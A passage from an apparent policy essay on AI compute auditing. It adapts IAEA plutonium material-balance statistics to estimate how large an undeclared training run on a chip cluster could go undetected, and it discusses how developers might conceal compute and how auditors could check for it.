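Deliberate deletion is easier to attribute, but the motive may still be unclear. A company can have good reasons to clear out old logs, as Egypt's officials had some good reasons to move the mummies. But it also gives up something useful. *What Broke & Why* describes how re-examining existing logs and saved models produced 22 findings for a small fraction of the cost of new experiments. The auditor should therefore ask when the developer decided to delete such material. A deletion rule that was in force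 before the run began is much easier to believe than one that first appears after a request for the logs.

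## How large an omission must be before it shows

An auditor can ask about crashes and deletion rules only after noticing a gap, and some omissions are too small to notice. Nuclear inspectors have this problem at plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder. Their measurements are never exact, so they expect a small gap even when nobody has taken anything, and they have calculated how large a theft must be before they can tell it from measurement error. The same calculation for chip-hours suggests that an auditor who compares only totals could miss a training run several times the size of the EU's threshold.

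### The material balance

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the formula that inspectors use:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give how much plutonium should be in the plant at the end of the period, and the last is how much the operator finds there. The result can be negative, in which case the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

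Rokkasho, a plant in northern Japan, separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group that monitors nuclear power, published the plant's figures for 2007.

| Rokkasho, 2007 | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 737 |
| Separated during the year | 1,880 |
| Shipped out | 0 |
| Expected closing stock | 2,617 |
| Actual closing stock | 2,612 |
| Difference | 5 |

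Radioactive decay and waste account for part of the difference. Even the full 5 kilograms is less than the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. How reassuring that is depends on how accurately the plant measured the rest.

### Why a loss has to be 3.3 times the error

Suppose inspectors could measure the same balance many times. The results would form a bell curve, with about two-thirds lying within one standard error of the true figure. The curve would centre on zero if nothing were missing and on 20 kilograms if someone had taken that much. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* describes the inspectors' task as detecting this shift, which is hard when the shift is small compared with the width of the curve.

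Inspectors have to decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman explain in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014) that the IAEA's advisers recommended a detection rate of at least 90 to 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. If the alarm level is set at 1.645 standard errors, an honest plant's balance will exceed it one time in twenty, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

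A theft of exactly 1.645 standard errors would trigger the alarm only half the time, since the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true loss as above it. To raise the detection rate to 95 per cent, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level:

smallest reliably detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error = 3.29 × standard error

| True loss, in standard errors | Chance of an alarm |
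|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 1.645 | 50% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3.29 | 95% |

The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 per cent of the amount handled at a plant that separates plutonium, a figure it has not changed since setting it in the 1970s. According to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, the physicist Marvin Miller used this figure to calculate the smallest reliably detectable loss at Rokkasho if the plant ran at full capacity and took stock once a year. He got 246 kilograms, enough for about thirty bombs. The standard error would be about 75 kilograms, so a theft of 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

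In 2007 Rokkasho handled about a quarter of what it would at full capacity. If the standard error was the usual 1 per cent of the amount handled, it was about 19 kilograms, and the smallest reliably detectable loss was about 62. The plant reported a gap of only 5 kilograms, and a loss of 62 would very rarely leave a gap that small. But a loss of up to about 36 kilograms (5 + 1.645 × 19), enough for four bombs, would still be consistent with the figures.

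A plant that handled 243 kilograms a year could reliably detect a loss of 8 kilograms, the amount needed for a bomb. With the same percentage error, a plant ten times as large could reliably detect only losses of 80 kilograms or more.

Large losses do go unnoticed. At Thorp, a British plant, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium inside the building, and according to Lyman nobody noticed for eight months. Nobody was hiding the leak, and the first warning came from the plant's accounting figures, not from its safety instruments, several of which were broken.

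### A cluster of 100,000 chips

The balance is simpler for chips. Nobody can store an unused chip-hour, so the opening and closing stocks are both zero. The receipts are the hours the chips were available, and the shipments are the hours that declared jobs used.

A hypothetical cluster has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs at 40 per cent utilisation. For a 90-day period, its developer declares one training run of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

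| | Chip-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 216 million | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Declared run | 125 million | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Unaccounted for | 91 million | 1.3 × 10^26 |

The auditor does not need statistics to see this gap, which is large enough for a second run of thirteen times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The developer would have to explain it, perhaps with a list of experiments, restarts and hours spent answering users' questions. Even if the list accounted for all 91 million chip-hours, the auditor would still have to work out how large a run the measurement error could hide.

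If the standard error is 5 per cent of the total, it comes to 10.8 million chip-hours. The smallest reliably detectable loss is 3.29 times that, or about 36 million chip-hours. A hidden run of that size could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold.

A hidden run at the threshold needs only 6.9 million chip-hours, about two-thirds of one standard error. It would trigger an alarm 16 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a cluster with no hidden run. The auditor could lower the alarm level enough to catch 95 per cent of such runs, but the alarm would then go off for 84 per cent of clusters with no hidden run.

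Kuperman and colleagues warn that when false alarms are frequent, operators may ignore them or switch the detectors off. In his earlier paper, Lyman argued that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as air travellers accept security checks. That makes sense for a moderate increase, but not when the alarm sounds for five in six honestly reported clusters.

The 5 per cent figure is invented and may be optimistic. If the developer's engineers reached 44 per cent utilisation while the auditor assumed 40, the 11 million chip-hours they saved on the declared run would be enough for a hidden run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

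To catch a run at the threshold 95 per cent of the time, the auditor would need a standard error of about 1 per cent, the same as the IAEA expects at a plutonium plant. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the speed of Llama 3's training varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day, so timing the chips only at night could alone cause an error that large.

The problem grows with the cluster, as it does with a plutonium plant.

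| Chips running for 90 days | Smallest reliably detectable run, 5% error | Smallest reliably detectable run, 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 20,000 | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 × 10^26 FLOP |

An auditor with a 5 per cent error could therefore enforce the threshold on a cluster of up to about 20,000 chips. Erben and colleagues note that the AI Act provides for updates to the threshold as technology changes. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the auditor could easily catch a run of that size on the 100,000-chip cluster.

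Making the auditor's job easier is a poor reason to raise the threshold, though there may be good ones. When the IAEA found that it could not reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium, it adopted for a time a looser standard based on what its instruments could detect. Kuperman and colleagues object that the IAEA should have improved its inspections to meet the original standard.

### Errors that do not average out

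The percentage error in the total can fall as a cluster grows. The IAEA's 2001 glossary distinguishes random errors, which vary from one measurement to the next and tend to cancel out, from systematic errors, which push every measurement the same way. If each of the 100,000 chips had its own meter, with an independent error of about 5 per cent, the error in the total would be less than 0.02 per cent. The auditor could then reliably detect a hidden run as small as about 112,000 chip-hours.

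The auditor's error is unlikely to average out across many chips, because a wrong assumption about utilisation affects every chip in the same way. If that assumption is the largest source of error, the auditor would do better to spend money on finding out how fast the declared job can run than on installing more meters.

Closing the balance more often helps in some cases. Kuperman and colleagues discuss weekly balances for plutonium plants, which would limit how much error can build up between stocktakings. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, because staff have to clean out the equipment and measure what they find. Chips are much easier to audit, since an auditor can read a meter while the chips are running.

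The invented cluster provides 16.8 million chip-hours a week. With a 5 per cent error, the auditor could reliably detect 2.8 million missing chip-hours, so a developer that completed a threshold-sized run within that week would probably be caught. If the developer spread the run over the whole 90 days, the run would use only about 540,000 chip-hours a week, too few to detect reliably.

The auditor can look for a slow loss like this by adding up the weekly gaps. If each week's error is random, the errors partly cancel while the losses accumulate, and the chance of an alarm over the 90 days rises to about 75 per cent. If the error is systematic, it accumulates as fast as the losses do, and the chance stays at 16 per cent.

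### Empty slots and running totals

The IAEA expects some plutonium to be unaccounted for only where a plant handles it in bulk. Where the material stays in separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the unaccounted amount should be zero, and inspectors investigate any discrepancy.

If thieves had taken a single vessel from the sixteen-compartment casket in Tutankhamun's tomb, Howard Carter would have seen the empty slot as soon as he lifted the lid. But he could hardly have distinguished the theft of a cupful of oil from each jar in the Annexe from the effects of three thousand years of drying out.

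AI records also include both countable items and bulk quantities.

| Record | Kind | How an omission would show | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with serial numbers | Countable | A listed chip is absent | A chip's presence does not reveal what it computed |
| Numbered log entries | Countable | A number is missing | The developer may never have numbered the hidden work |
| Saved copies of the model | Countable | A copy is missing from a regular series | A hidden run's whole series may be missing |
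| Energy | Bulk | The total is too high for the declared work | Energy per operation varies |
| Utilisation | Bulk | The declared work took longer than it should have | The auditor has to estimate the right speed |

An auditor can count the chips and the elapsed hours exactly, but has to estimate how many of those chip-hours a declared job needed.

Counting is powerful when somebody other than the developer issued the numbers, as a chip maker does with serial numbers. Suppose the developer secretly moves some chips to another building and leaves dummies in their place, a trick that the IAEA lists for fuel assemblies. A run at the threshold would need about 3,200 chips for the full 90 days. The IAEA's 2001 glossary has a formula for how many items to check:

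*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

Here *N* is the number of items, *d* is the number of false ones, *n* is the number the inspector checks, and *β* is the chance that the inspector misses every false one. With *N* = 100,000, *d* = 3,200 and *β* = 0.05, *n* is about 94. An inspector who checked the serial numbers of 94 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy, as long as the dummies could not show valid numbers. The IAEA's usual "high" detection rate of 90 per cent would take 72 checks, and its "low" rate of 20 per cent would take only seven.

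A developer could avoid this check by leaving every chip in place and using each one 46 minutes a day for the hidden run. All the serial numbers would be correct, and each chip would lose only 3 per cent of its time. The IAEA calls a dummy item a gross defect and a slightly depleted one a bias defect, which inspectors can find only by measuring accurately. The hidden run would be a small loss from a bulk quantity, which is hard to see.

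Like Shavit's inspectors, the auditor can treat chip time as a collection of items and check random ones. A run at the threshold takes up about 3 per cent of the cluster's time however the developer spreads it, so about 94 checks would again give a 95 per cent chance of finding it, compared with 16 per cent from checking the total. But this works only if the chips keep a trustworthy record of their work, such as Shavit's memory snapshots, and most do not.

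### Shrinking the remainder

Supporters of compute accounting reasonably reply that if the auditor can reliably match each verified job to particular chips and hours, the bulk error applies only to the remaining chip time.

Suppose the auditor matches verified jobs to 200 million of the cluster's 216 million chip-hours. A 5 per cent error on the other 16 million would be 0.8 million, and the smallest loss the auditor could reliably detect would fall from 36 million chip-hours to 2.6 million. If the auditor could match just over 209 million, about 97 per cent of the total, the remainder would be too small to contain a run at the threshold.

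*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this argument is "non-trivial" for most ways of checking what chips do. One difficulty is that a chip assigned to a declared job may have finished early and then worked on something else. The auditor can rerun part of the job and time it instead of assuming a utilisation rate, which helps if the developer has not padded the code to make it run longer.

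The developer could also exaggerate its declared work. The IAEA distinguishes two ways of hiding a theft of plutonium. An operator can record the reduced stock truthfully and hope that the gap looks like measurement error, or it can falsely record that a container is still full. The material balance may reveal the gap, but an inspector has to measure the container to find the false record.

A developer hiding a run has the same choice. It can leave the run out of its list of jobs and rely on measurement error to hide the gap, or inflate the other jobs until the total matches. Baker and colleagues describe a developer that runs a job once and claims to have run it several times. Another trick is to claim that a large model produced answers that a smaller calculation could have predicted. The auditor can look for duplicate jobs and ask for the intermediate results of the large model's calculations,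 which are harder to produce with little compute than its answers.

These checks require the developer to keep far more than a list of jobs. For a cluster that answers users' questions, the developer would have to store the questions so the auditor could rerun a sample. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of answering them. Privacy is a harder problem, because some AI companies offer customers a service that keeps no data. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own.

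Even with the questions on file, an honest rerun may give a different answer, because some models send a question to different parts of the network depending on which other questions arrive at the same time. The auditor may therefore have to rerun the whole batch. The auditor would also need secure machines that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify* calls "a tall order".

By 1994 a nuclear fuel plant at Tokaimura in Japan had about 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator believed it was powder stuck inside the equipment and had an instrument to measure it there, but Lyman reports that the instrument's error was about 15 per cent. That is 10 kilograms, more than enough plutonium for a bomb, so the IAEA could not rule out a theft. It asked the operator to cut open the sealed boxes that held the equipment and measure the powder directly.

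The operator refused until an outside group made the discrepancy public. It then shut the plant, recovered the powder and replaced equipment, at a cost of $100 million. By November 1996 it had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kilograms.
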